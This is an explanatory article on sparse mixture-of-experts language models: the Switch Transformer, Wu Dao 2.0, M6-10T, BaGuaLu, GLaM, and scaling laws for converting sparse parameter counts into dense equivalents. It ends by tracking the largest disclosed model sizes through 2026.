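Fedus and colleagues measured quality by the average log probability the model gives to the correct token, a negative number that is better when closer to zero. The smallest Switch model, with 32 experts and 32-bit numbers throughout, reached −1.718 early in training and processed 1,160 examples a second. With 16-bit numbers it processed 1,390 a second, but training broke down and the score was −3.780. The researchers then used 32-bit numbers only inside the router and converted its results back to 16 bits before sending anything to other chips. With this change, the model reached −1.716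 and still processed 1,390 examples a second.

They also reduced the usual scale of the random initial weights tenfold. Across three runs of 3,500 steps, average quality improved from −3.60 to −2.72, and the standard deviation fell from 0.68 to 0.01.

A different problem comes up in fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a specific task. Such tasks often have few examples, which a model with billions of parameters can memorise. The usual remedy is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Fedus and colleagues switched off 10% in the ordinary parts and 40% inside the experts. In their table, this raised two scores by half a point compared with 10% everywhere and left the other two the same, although they write that it improved results on four tasks.

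### What the extra experts added

The researchers could test their hypothesis most cleanly on small models. They took T5-Base, a dense model with 223 million parameters, and built sparse versions of it with up to 256 experts. Each version does about as much arithmetic per token as T5-Base, and they trained them all for equally long.

| Total parameters | Average log probability | Typical probability of the correct token |
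|---|---|---|
| 223 million (dense) | −1.636 | 19.5% |
| 1.1 billion | −1.505 | 22.2% |
| 2.0 billion | −1.474 | 22.9% |
| 3.8 billion | −1.444 | 23.6% |
| 7.4 billion | −1.432 | 23.9% |
| 14.7 billion | −1.427 | 24.0% |

The last column converts the logarithm back into a probability. The hypothesis holds, since each increase in total parameters improved the predictions with almost no extra arithmetic. But the first fivefold increase helped more than the next thirteenfold increase, and the final doubling added almost nothing. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge these diminishing returns and cite them as a reason to enlarge the rest of the model too.

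Training speed improved more. A Switch model with 64 experts needed 60,000 training steps to match the quality that T5-Base reached after 450,000. On the same 32 processor cores, it took a seventh of the time. It also reached T5-Large's quality 2.5 times faster than T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. A sparse model trained on 101 languages beat its dense counterpart in every one.

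The case for using one expert per token instead of two is less clear-cut. With 128 experts and a capacity factor of 1, the Switch model reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours, while an older design with two experts per token took 80.1. At a capacity factor of 2, the older design was slightly faster, at 68.7 hours to Switch's 72.8. Using a single expert therefore has an advantage when memory is tight and each expert has few slots for tokens, as is usual in very large models.

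Fedus and colleagues also tried to transfer the gains to a model that is easier to run. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's outputs. A 223-million-parameter dense model trained this way kept about 30% of a 3.8-billion-parameter Switch model's improvement over T5-Base, so most of the improvement depended on having the extra parameters at run time.

### Switch-C and Switch-XXL

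The team scaled the design up into two models. Switch-C has the record number of parameters, with a great many experts in a fairly small network. Switch-XXL has a quarter as many parameters but does about seven times as much arithmetic, the same amount as T5-XXL, the largest version of T5.

| | T5-XXL | Switch-XXL | Switch-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 11 billion | 395 billion | 1,571 billion |
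| Experts per sparse layer, as listed | none | 64 | 2,048 |
| Layers with experts | none | every other one | all |
| Layers in each stack | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,080 |
| Operations per sequence | 6.3 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 0.89 trillion |
| Average log probability after 250,000 steps | −1.147 | −1.086 | −1.096 |
| The same after 500,000 steps | −1.095 | −1.008 | −1.043 |

Readers can check Switch-C's figure of 1.6 trillion parameters from its dimensions. Each expert has two matrices of 2,080 by 6,144, for a total of 25.6 million parameters. There are 2,048 experts in each of 30 layers, 15 in the encoder and 15 in the decoder, which gives 1,570 billion. All but about a billion of Switch-C's parameters are therefore in its experts, and each token uses one of the 2,048 experts in each layer.

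The table lists 64 experts per sparse layer for Switch-XXL, but the same calculation then gives only about 200 billion parameters. With 128 experts it gives the reported 395 billion, so the 64 is probably a mistake.

Both sparse models learned faster than T5-XXL. Fedus and colleagues report that Switch-C reached a given quality four times as fast with the same computing resources. In the table, Switch-C matched T5-XXL in half as many steps (250,000 rather than 500,000), and each step took a seventh of the arithmetic. Based on arithmetic alone, the gain would be fourteenfold. The reported gain is smaller, presumably because sending tokens between the experts' chips takes time. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the sparse models, since T5-XXL had trained on an easier version of the web text that contained more duplicates.

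Switch-XXL made better predictions than Switch-C, even though it has a quarter as many parameters. Switch-C showed no instability in training, but Switch-XXL was sometimes unstable despite all the precautions, and the team stopped short of the million steps used to train T5-XXL. They tested a version of Switch-XXL trained on 503 billion tokens, about half as many as T5-XXL. They do not give a token count for Switch-C, but if it used the same batches of about a million tokens as their smaller models, 500,000 steps would come to about 524 billion tokens.

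Better prediction did not always lead to better results on language tasks.

| Test | Task | Switch-XXL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a given passage | 89.7 | 91.3 (best published) |
| SuperGLUE | Mixed tests of language understanding | 87.5 | 89.3 (T5-XXL) |
| ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 65.7 | 49.4 (best published) |
| Natural Questions | Recall facts without a source text | 34.4 | 32.8 (T5-XXL) |
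| WebQuestions | Recall facts without a source text | 41.0 | 37.2 (T5-XXL) |
| TriviaQA | Recall facts without a source text | 47.5 | 42.9 (T5-XXL) |

Switch-XXL did better on all three tests of factual recall but worse on SuperGLUE, which relies more on reasoning. The researchers found a similar pattern across their models, though they caution that they would need more runs to be sure. On TriviaQA, a sparse model tended to beat a dense one that predicted text equally well, while on SuperGLUE the dense model often won, especially at large sizes. The smaller Switch models improved on most tasks, including SuperGLUE, with exceptions on a set of school science questions. On the harder half of that set, T5-Base scored 35.5 and its sparse counterpart scored 32.8.

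The paper reports only one task score for the trillion-parameter model, 87.7 on SQuAD, compared with 89.6 for Switch-XXL. Fedus and colleagues call this a striking anomaly, because the two models predict text about equally well. They point to Switch-XXL's much greater arithmetic per token, and conclude that the separate effects of parameters and arithmetic on task performance are "poorly understood". This is only one score, but it counts against using the 1.6 trillion parameters as a measure of ability.

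Google released the code and the trained models, so outsiders can count Switch-C's parameters and rerun its tests. This isn't easy, because the parameters take up about 3 terabytes at 16 bits each.

### Wu Dao 2.0

Less than five months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and about a tenth more than Switch-C. The first version of Wu Dao was then less than three months old. The announcement is usually dated 31 May 2021, but *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (Hua, 2021), a launch report for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, and the Global Times both date it to 1 June, at the academy's conference in Beijing.

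The academy presented the size as an achievement in itself. Hua reports that the academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, called large models combined with large amounts of computing power a feasible path to artificial general intelligence, and compared such models to power stations that burn data and supply intelligence to every kind of application. Tang Jie, the academy's deputy head of research, said the aim was for machines to think like people and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human.

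The academy also reported training the model on 4.9 terabytes of images and text. One can't work out the number of training tokens from this figure, because an image takes up far more storage than a sentence, and training can use the same data several times or use only part of it. Without the number of tokens and the number of active parameters, one can't apply the rule for training compute to Wu Dao 2.0 either.

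Wu Dao was a project with several models, and it isn't obvious which one had 1.75 trillion parameters. Tsinghua University, where Tang is a professor, highlighted Wen Hui, a model that could write poems and produce images and videos. The university described Wen Hui as "partly trained on" the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, which doesn't make clear how the two were related. It also repeated the academy's claim that Wen Hui came close to human performance at poetry in Turing tests. Press reports were often vaguer. For instance, Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described Wu Dao as having been "trained on 1.75 trillion parameters", which confuses parameters with training data.

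The benchmark results claimed for Wu Dao don't measure what 1.75 trillion parameters can do, even if they are all correct, because the academy tested what the technology blog TechEngines (2021) calls sub-models, such as the image generator CogView. The blog reported that Wu Dao had beaten several American models. It listed wins over OpenAI's CLIP at recognising images without specific training to classify them, over CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching images with captions, and over OpenAI's DALL-E at generating images.

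Outsiders had much better access to the software. *FastMoE* (2021) introduced the open-source system that the academy called the cornerstone of Wu Dao 2.0. Until then, the only system for training sparse models at scale ran on Google's own chips and software. FastMoE works with Nvidia-style graphics processors (GPUs) and with PyTorch, the programming framework most researchers use. It spreads experts over many machines and collects the tokens for each expert into a batch, so the chip can process them together. The paper reports a trial on a GPT-type model with 96 experts per layer. This trial shows that the software worked, but not that anyone had trained a trillion-parameter model with it.

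Two of FastMoE's developers discussed it in an interview with the search company Zeta Alpha (2021) a few weeks after the launch. Tang, who led the Wu Dao project, said it would have been very hard to reach a trillion parameters without the software. Jiaao He, its main developer, said that batching tokens had made it up to 47 times as fast as processing them one by one, which is a very slow method. Both were more cautious than the launch reports about the benefits of so many parameters. Tang said there was no guarantee that a sparse model with more parameters would perform better, and Jiaao He said that the general ability of such models was "still unclear".

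Tang also mentioned that support for a load-balancing loss was still in progress. Fedus and colleagues had treated that loss as an essential part of Switch. The academy may have used an unreleased version of the software, or it may have trained Wu Dao 2.0 without the loss. Leaving it out may not have hurt the model much, since Alibaba's researchers later omitted the loss from their own ten-trillion-parameter model and reported little effect on quality.

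In January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE*, from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, reviewed training systems for sparse models and noted that results from large-scale, end-to-end training with FastMoE "are not available yet". Nobody seems to have since published the 1.75-trillion-parameter model's parameters, a technical paper on it or an independent test of it. Its number of experts, number of active parameters and length of training are undocumented.

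The parameter count of 1.75 trillion is believable, because Google had already trained a model of nearly that size and the academy had software that could build one. But the academy is the only source for the count, and there is no public evidence of how well the model worked.

### M6-10T

A model can have an enormous parameter count but little training, as Alibaba showed in October 2021. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported a ten-trillion-parameter model for text and images that was trained in about ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Its width is only 1,024, a twelfth of GPT-3's, but it has 10,240 experts in each of its 48 layers. Each expert has two matrices of 1,024 by 9,984 numbers, or 20.4 million parameters, so the experts across all layers have 10.05 trillion parameters.

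Storing that many parameters was the main difficulty. At 16 bits each, they take up 20 terabytes, and training needs several times as much room for its intermediate results. Even with 32 gigabytes of memory each, the 512 GPUs would hold only about 16 terabytes in total. The team therefore moved part of the model to the ordinary memory of the host computers, about 750 gigabytes for every eight GPUs. Copying parameters back and forth is slow, and a single training step took around 180 seconds.

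To save time, Lin and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared a single set of parameters. The model still performed the calculations of a 48-layer network but stored only about a forty-eighth as many parameters. These fitted on 256 GPUs without any copying, and each training step took 14 seconds. In the second stage, every layer started with its own copy of the shared parameters, and the copies diverged as training continued. The model had ten trillion different parameters only in this second stage.

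The ten days of training covered 15,000 steps. If both step times held throughout, the first stage took about 11,000 steps and the second about 4,000, but the second took about eight of the ten days because its steps were much slower. M6-10T was therefore in effect a model with about 210 billion parameters for most of its training steps.

It was also trained on little data. The batch size was 8 examples per GPU, so 15,000 steps on 512 GPUs would cover at most 61 million examples. If each example were 512 tokens long, as in the paper's smaller experiments, the total would be no more than about 31 billion tokens, a tenth of what GPT-3 was trained on. The actual total was probably lower because the first stage used half as many GPUs.

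The researchers wanted to test the training method, and they have good evidence that it works. When they trained the model for about three days without the shared-parameter stage, it completed only 1,300 steps, and its predictions were much worse than those of the two-stage version after the same amount of time. M6-10T also learned more from each example than Alibaba's earlier one-trillion-parameter model did. Lin and colleagues explicitly left open whether any of this would make the model better at actual tasks, and they expected a model of that size to be difficult to fine-tune.

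Their own tests at a smaller scale give some reason for doubt. A two-stage model with 1.4 billion parameters barely beat one a quarter of its size, with 350 million, at predicting Wikipedia text. Their perplexities were 16.52 and 16.59 (lower is better). The larger model did slightly worse at summarising news, though it might well have pulled ahead with more training or better fine-tuning.

### BaGuaLu and 174 trillion parameters

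BaGuaLu is a system for training sparse models on the newest of China's Sunway supercomputers. In June 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese team had used the machine to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, and compared the model's sophistication to a human brain's. The comparison is based on the number of synapses in the brain, as was Cerebras's "brain-scale" advertising in 2021.

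The newspaper had some support for the word "train". *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, reports in its Chinese abstract that they trained a model of this size on a Chinese exascale supercomputer, which can perform at least a billion billion operations a second. But the abstract of the paper that introduced BaGuaLu claims only that the system can train a model with 174 trillion parameters. Researchers can demonstrate that in a few training steps, by showing that the model fits in memory and that the calculation runs at a reasonable speed, but teaching the model anything useful would take far longer.

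For their demonstration, Ma and colleagues had to divide the work among the processors, find room for the data, choose the precision of the numbers and keep the load on the experts balanced while the program ran. Storing 174 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 350 terabytes, a thousand times as much as GPT-3 needs, so getting the model to run at all was a considerable feat. Their abstract does not mention a training time, a token count or a test score, and the project does not seem to have produced a finished model of that size.

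By total parameters alone, BaGuaLu passed the 100 trillion that Jensen Huang had projected for 2023, and did so before that year. However, Huang's chart showed fully trained, usable models such as GPT-3. Nobody is known to have produced a model of that kind with 100 trillion parameters by 2023.

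## Was a sparse trillion-parameter model bigger than GPT-3?

Switch-C was bigger than GPT-3 in total parameters, with nine times as many, but it used fewer than 1% as many on each token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of parameters Switch-C uses per token at 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, raised this problem when Villalobos and Jaime Sevilla were starting to collect parameter counts. He pointed out that Switch and GShard were obvious outliers in their data, and argued that a parameter in a sparse model is worth much less than one in GPT-3, because most of a sparse model's parameters are idle at any moment and an idle parameter can hardly improve the result. Large embedding tables have the same weakness, since each input uses only a few of their rows. Branwen therefore suggested comparing models by how much arithmetic they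 do when they run. He guessed that Switch used perhaps 20 billion parameters at a time, so if Du and colleagues' count is right, his argument was stronger than he realised. He also suspected that sparse models memorise more and abstract less, though he called this much more speculative.

One weakness of the argument is that a parameter idle for one token may be used for the next. In the Switch experiments, every increase in the number of experts improved the predictions of T5-Base without adding arithmetic per token, so the amount of arithmetic can't be all that matters. Du and colleagues also say that sparse models do especially well at recalling facts, which suggests that the extra parameters store knowledge.

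Even if both counts matter, it isn't clear how much an extra stored parameter improves a model. The most direct way to find out is to train sparse and dense models and compare them.

### GLaM against GPT-3

Google's GLaM has 1.2 trillion total parameters and 96.6 billion active, so it does far more arithmetic per token than Switch-C. It has 64 layers with a width of 8,192. Every second layer has 64 experts, and the router sends each token to two of them. Based on these dimensions, the chosen experts account for 34.4 billion of the active parameters, attention for another 34.4 billion, the ordinary feed-forward parts for 25.8 billion and the vocabulary for 2.1 billion. Nearly two thirds of the active parameters are in parts that run for every token.

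| | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 96.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 600 billion |
| Operations per token when running | 350 billion | 180 billion |
| Energy used in training | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh |
| Average score, no worked examples | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Average score, one example | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Average score, several examples | 65.2 | 68.1 |

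The scores are averages over 29 language tasks. GLaM scored higher than GPT-3 in all three settings with about half the arithmetic per token. But the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for training GLaM, about 10% more than for GPT-3, because GLaM was trained on twice as many tokens. Much of the energy saving in the table therefore came from Google's newer chips and software, which Du and colleagues credit along with the sparse design.

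Du and colleagues also tested GLaM after only 280 billion tokens, when it had used about half of GPT-3's training compute. It beat GPT-3 by a wide margin in four of six settings and matched it in another. This is better evidence for sparsity, but the two models had still learned from different text, which can matter a great deal. When they trained a smaller GLaM on web pages they had filtered for quality, it consistently beat an identical model trained on unfiltered pages.

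The cleanest comparison is with the dense models that the team trained on GLaM's data. On tasks that involve writing an answer, the sparse models consistently beat dense models that did a similar amount of computation. On tasks that involve choosing an answer, the two kinds performed about equally at small sizes, and the sparse models did better at larger sizes.

Du and colleagues also compare GLaM with Switch-C on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. They give scores of 75.8 for GLaM and 47.5 for Switch-C, and attribute the difference to GLaM's larger experts. But Fedus and colleagues reported the 47.5 score for Switch-XXL, which has 395 billion parameters, so Du and colleagues probably weren't comparing two trillion-parameter models.

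### Sparse and dense models trained side by side

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta (2021) made a more controlled comparison in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained sparse and dense models on 300 billion tokens each from the same collection of English text. Each sparse model has the same depth and width as a dense one, but has 512 experts in every second layer, and each token goes to two of them. The sparse models need somewhat more arithmetic than their dense counterparts, about 30% more for the largest pair.

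| Sparse model, total parameters | Dense counterpart | No examples, sparse and dense | Several examples, sparse and dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 125 million | 62.4 and 53.6 | 55.4 and 50.7 |
| 52 billion | 355 million | 68.2 and 60.4 | 61.5 and 56.0 |
| 207 billion | 1.3 billion | 70.7 and 66.8 | 65.4 and 62.7 |
| 1.1 trillion | 6.7 billion | 75.0 and 72.2 | 70.1 and 69.3 |

The scores without examples are averages over six tasks, and those with examples are over three. The sparse model scored higher in every comparison, but its lead was smaller for larger models. Without examples, it fell from 8.8 points in the smallest pair to 2.8 in the largest, and with examples it fell from 4.7 to 0.8. Google's team had seen the opposite trend on tasks that involve choosing an answer, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

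Meta's dense 13-billion-parameter model scored 74.2 without examples and 71.8 with them. GPT-3's published results average 76.9 on both sets. The trillion-parameter model therefore scored higher than the 13-billion-parameter model without examples, lower than it with them, and lower than GPT-3 in both settings. Interpolating between the nearest dense models puts its equivalent size at about 28 billion parameters without examples and 8 billion with them. These estimates are crude, especially the first, which relies on models from two developers, but both are far below GPT-3's 175 billion. However, Artetxe and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 19 times as much compute to train as the sparse model.

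The value of the extra parameters also depended on the test. On text similar to the training data, sparse models matched dense models that had used 8 to 16 times as much compute. On a more varied collection, they matched dense models that had used 2 to 4 times as much, and on a set of mathematics problems the trillion-parameter model did only slightly better than its dense counterpart. Fine-tuning sometimes made sparse models worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it lowered the 207-billion-parameter model's score from 70.5 to 42.2, while raising the dense counterpart's from 58.4 to 74.1. Artetxe and colleagues caution that they used the same fine-tuning method for both kinds of model, and that their settings, which follow GPT-3, may not suit sparse models.

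### The effective parameter count

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a general formula that converts a sparse model's size into that of an equally good dense model (*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, 2022). They trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens. They started from six dense networks with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and made versions with 2 to 512 experts in every second layer, trying three ways of assigning tokens to experts.

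More experts always helped, but they helped large networks less. With the best routing method, doubling the number of experts lowered the prediction error by about 2.4% in the smallest network and 1.3% in the largest. The fitted formula captures this with a term that combines size and experts:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

L is the prediction error, N is the number of active parameters, and the logarithms are to base 10. Ê is an adjusted count of experts that levels off as the number of experts grows. In the fit for the best routing method, 64 experts count as 54, 512 count as 195, and the adjusted count never exceeds 314. A dense layer, which has one expert, counts as 1.85.

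For that method, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. Because a and b are negative, the error falls as the network or the number of experts grows. Because c is positive, experts help less as N grows. Their benefit is proportional to b + c log N, so the formula predicts that routing stops helping once log N reaches 0.108/0.009 = 12, at a trillion active parameters. With unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues get 937 billion.

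The effective parameter count is the size of the dense model that would have the same error. To find it, one sets the formula for the sparse model equal to the formula for a dense one and solves for the dense model's size. The answer can be rearranged into a weighted average, of the kind that multiplies numbers instead of adding them:

effective parameters = N^(1 − w) × cutoff^w

The weight w depends only on the number of experts. It is 0.17 for 64 experts and 0.23 for 512, and it never exceeds about 0.25. So a sparse model behaves like a dense one with somewhat more parameters than the sparse model's active count, and the gain is small if that count is already near the cutoff.

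Switch-C has 1.5 billion active parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, so w is 0.245 and the effective count is about 7 billion. That may be a little low, since Switch-C predicted text better than the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. Meta's largest model has about 8.8 billion active parameters, calculated from its dimensions. The formula gives it an effective count of 26 billion, close to the higher of the two estimates from its test scores. GLaM's effective count is about 140 billion. All three are below GPT-3's 175 billion, although GLaM comes near it and got better scores than GPT-3 with different data and longer training. The formula was fitted to networks that had at most 1.3 billion active parameters and mostly sent each token to one expert, so these figures extrapolate well beyond them.

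Even for a single model, the effective parameter count changes with the test. For a network with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, Clark and colleagues calculated an effective count of 370 million on text like the training data, 284 million on a test of guessing a passage's last word, and 535 million on a varied collection of other texts.

The cutoff is much less certain than the effective count of a small model. Clark and colleagues put it at 85 and 83 billion for the other two routing methods, which used a router trained by reinforcement learning and a fixed rule, respectively. Recalculating these cutoffs from the published coefficients, which have only three decimal places, gives 32 and 215 billion. The researchers warn that a tiny error in b can shift the prediction by orders of magnitude. They also expected the cutoff to rise with more training data. As a check, they used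 reinforcement learning to train the router in a larger network with a base size of 7 billion parameters and 64 experts, which still clearly beat a dense model of that base size.

### Longer training and smaller experts

The main reason to doubt the cutoff is the fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but a dense trillion-parameter model would get only 0.13 per parameter from that much text, so any prediction about it describes a barely trained model.

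In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the length of training and the size of the experts. In earlier models, each expert was usually as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues divided each expert into G smaller ones, calling G the granularity, and sent every token to G times as many experts. This leaves the total and active parameter counts almost unchanged.

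*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives a simple example of why this can help. Suppose a model has to handle three topics in three languages. If each token uses one large expert, the model needs nine experts, one for each combination. If each token can use two smaller experts, the model needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages, because it can combine them.

From more than 100 training runs, Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula for sparse models with 64 times as many expert parameters as a dense layer would have:

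error = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

N is now the total parameter count without embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. Raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the bracket from 20.2 to 18.5. Because the error falls slowly as N grows, this reduces the error about as much as doubling the total number of parameters. In practice, G can't rise indefinitely because the router has to score more experts as G increases. One small model took longer to reach the same quality with G = 16 than with G = 8.

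Krajewski and colleagues found no cutoff beyond which sparse models lose their advantage, provided that model size, data and granularity are chosen optimally. They estimate that a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the advantage exceeds 40-fold above 10²⁵ FLOP. This contradicts Meta's experiments, which used large experts and a fixed amount of data and found that the lead narrowed. But the largest models Krajewski and colleagues trained had only 3.7 billion total parameters, or roughly 90 million active, and even the longest run at that size would have taken only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 40-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

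Their explanation of the earlier result is also incomplete. They argue that Clark and colleagues saw a cutoff because very large models were badly undertrained, and that dense models do better in that condition. But their own two formulas don't show dense models overtaking sparse ones. At 130 billion tokens and a trillion active parameters, the sparse formula gives an error of 1.73 and the dense one gives 2.01. The revised formula is still a reason to distrust the old cutoff.

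Later work has added more variables. *Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts* fits sparse and dense models with one formula, in which the number of experts changes how much extra parameters and extra data help. A sparse model therefore has no fixed dense equivalent, because the equivalent size depends on how long both models train. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier formulas and finds that each leaves out at least one relevant variable. Clark and colleagues' formula leaves out both data and granularity. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (January 2026) still described the studies as agreeing only that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most.

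### The square root rule

People who compare models often want a single number anyway, and many use an informal rule:

effective parameters ≈ √(total × active)

For Switch-C, this gives the square root of 1,571 billion times 1.5 billion, or about 49 billion. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of 2025, with 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active, it gives about 24 billion. By this rule, the newer model is about half the size of Switch-C, although it has more than three times as many active parameters.

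The rule is right for a dense model, because the total and active counts are the same, but it has little support for sparse ones. It seems not to have been fitted to data, and it ignores training length, granularity and the number of experts in use. It also sets no limit on effective size, so quadrupling the total always doubles it. By this rule, going from 3.8 to 14.7 billion total parameters in the Switch experiments should have helped about as much as nearly doubling the size of a dense model, but it barely improved the predictions.

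The three models of 2021 offer a rough test.

| Model | Square root rule | Clark and colleagues' formula | Comparison with dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | 49 billion | 7 billion | Better at prediction than an 11-billion-parameter model |
| Meta's 1.1-trillion-parameter model | 98 billion | 26 billion | Equivalent to about 8 or 28 billion, depending on the test |
| GLaM | 340 billion | 140 billion | Better scores than GPT-3, with different data |

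The rule gives an answer at least three times too high for Meta's model, the only one with dense counterparts of several sizes trained on the same text. It can also give an answer that is too low. For Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, the rule gives 25 billion, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as matching the dense model Llama 2 70B. The two models come from different developers, so better data or training could account for some of the discrepancy.

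Another conversion compares the cost of running models rather than the quality of their answers. Epoch AI estimates that, when producing short texts quickly, a model that uses an eighth of its experts for each token costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. At high speed, the chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory, and tokens from different users together need most of the experts.

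The choice of conversion makes a large difference for newer trillion-parameter models. Such a model needs about 31 billion active parameters to equal GPT-3 under the square root rule, but about 106 billion under Clark and colleagues' formula with 512 experts per layer.

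## How much has the largest disclosed model grown since 2021?

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a sparse model with 2.8 trillion total parameters. No developer had disclosed a larger model by December 2026, excluding M6-10T, BaGuaLu and some undocumented figures from Elon Musk. Kimi K3 has 1.6 times as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0, from five years earlier. When model sizes were growing tenfold a year, an increase of that size took about two and a half months.

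The apparent standstill depends on the starting model and on whether total or active parameters are counted. Since GPT-3, the largest total has doubled every 18 months, but Kimi K3 has fewer active parameters than GPT-3 did.

### Disclosed sizes from late 2021 to 2026

The developers reported all the counts in this table, and outsiders can check the counts for the open-weight models. Some of these models were not the largest of their time, but they show how developers moved from dense models to sparse ones.

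| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 530 billion (dense) | No |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion (dense) | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion (dense) | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Yes |
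| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | over 1 trillion | Not disclosed | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Yes |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Yes |
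| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | Yes |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Yes |

For about three years after PaLM, hardly anyone disclosed a model with a trillion parameters. One exception was Huawei's PanGu-Σ, a sparse model from March 2023 with 1.085 trillion parameters, but it was trained on only 329 billion tokens, not many more than GPT-3. In April 2025, Meta announced that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth, a sparse model with nearly 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active. Behemoth would have been larger than Wu Dao 2.0, but Meta never released it.

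According to NDTV, the largest Chinese models of the new generation before Kimi K3 were DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0, which was made by the delivery company Meituan. Both had 1.6 trillion parameters, the same number as Google's Switch-C in January 2021. Several developers then announced much larger models within a few months. Alibaba followed Kimi K3 almost immediately with Qwen3.8, and MiniMax, also Chinese, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

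Western open-weight models were smaller. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its predecessor, Large 3, had 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active. Large 4 increased the total by more than half but the active count by only a fifth. Mistral planned to publish the weights three weeks after the preview and had done so by the start of November, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

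Franzen also describes "Le Chaton Fat", a fictional Mistral model that became a popular joke in June 2026. Some versions of the joke gave it more than 30 trillion parameters, about thirty times as many as the real model turned out to have.

Outsiders can check the disclosed size of Amazon's Ergo against the size of its download. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) gives the total as 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active. According to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, the download takes up 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, which implies 1.11 trillion parameters. The most compressed version takes up 626 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. This is consistent with Amazon storing most of the model at a little over 4 bits per parameter and keeping some parts at higher precision.

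Headline figures can overstate growth. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the model, introduced in October 2026, as having 3 trillion parameters, but quotes the company calling it only "3T-class". Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3 more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. This doesn't normally add parameters, and the total is still 2.8 trillion. Taking the 3 trillion literally would show 7% growth in three months when there was none.

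### Growth depends on the starting model

Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in July 2026. That is a factor of 1.6 in 5.1 years, so the average yearly factor is

1.6^(1/5.1) = 1.096

or just under 10% growth a year. In orders of magnitude, it is 0.04 OOMs a year. The line that Villalobos's team fitted to all models of 2018 to 2022 rose by 0.9.

Other starting models give very different rates for the same end point, Kimi K3.

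| Starting model | Date | Total parameters | Kimi K3 as a multiple | Average change a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 16 | +57% | 18 months |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 1.8 | +11% | 6.6 years |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | 1.6 | +10% | 7.6 years |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | 5.3 | +42% | 2 years |
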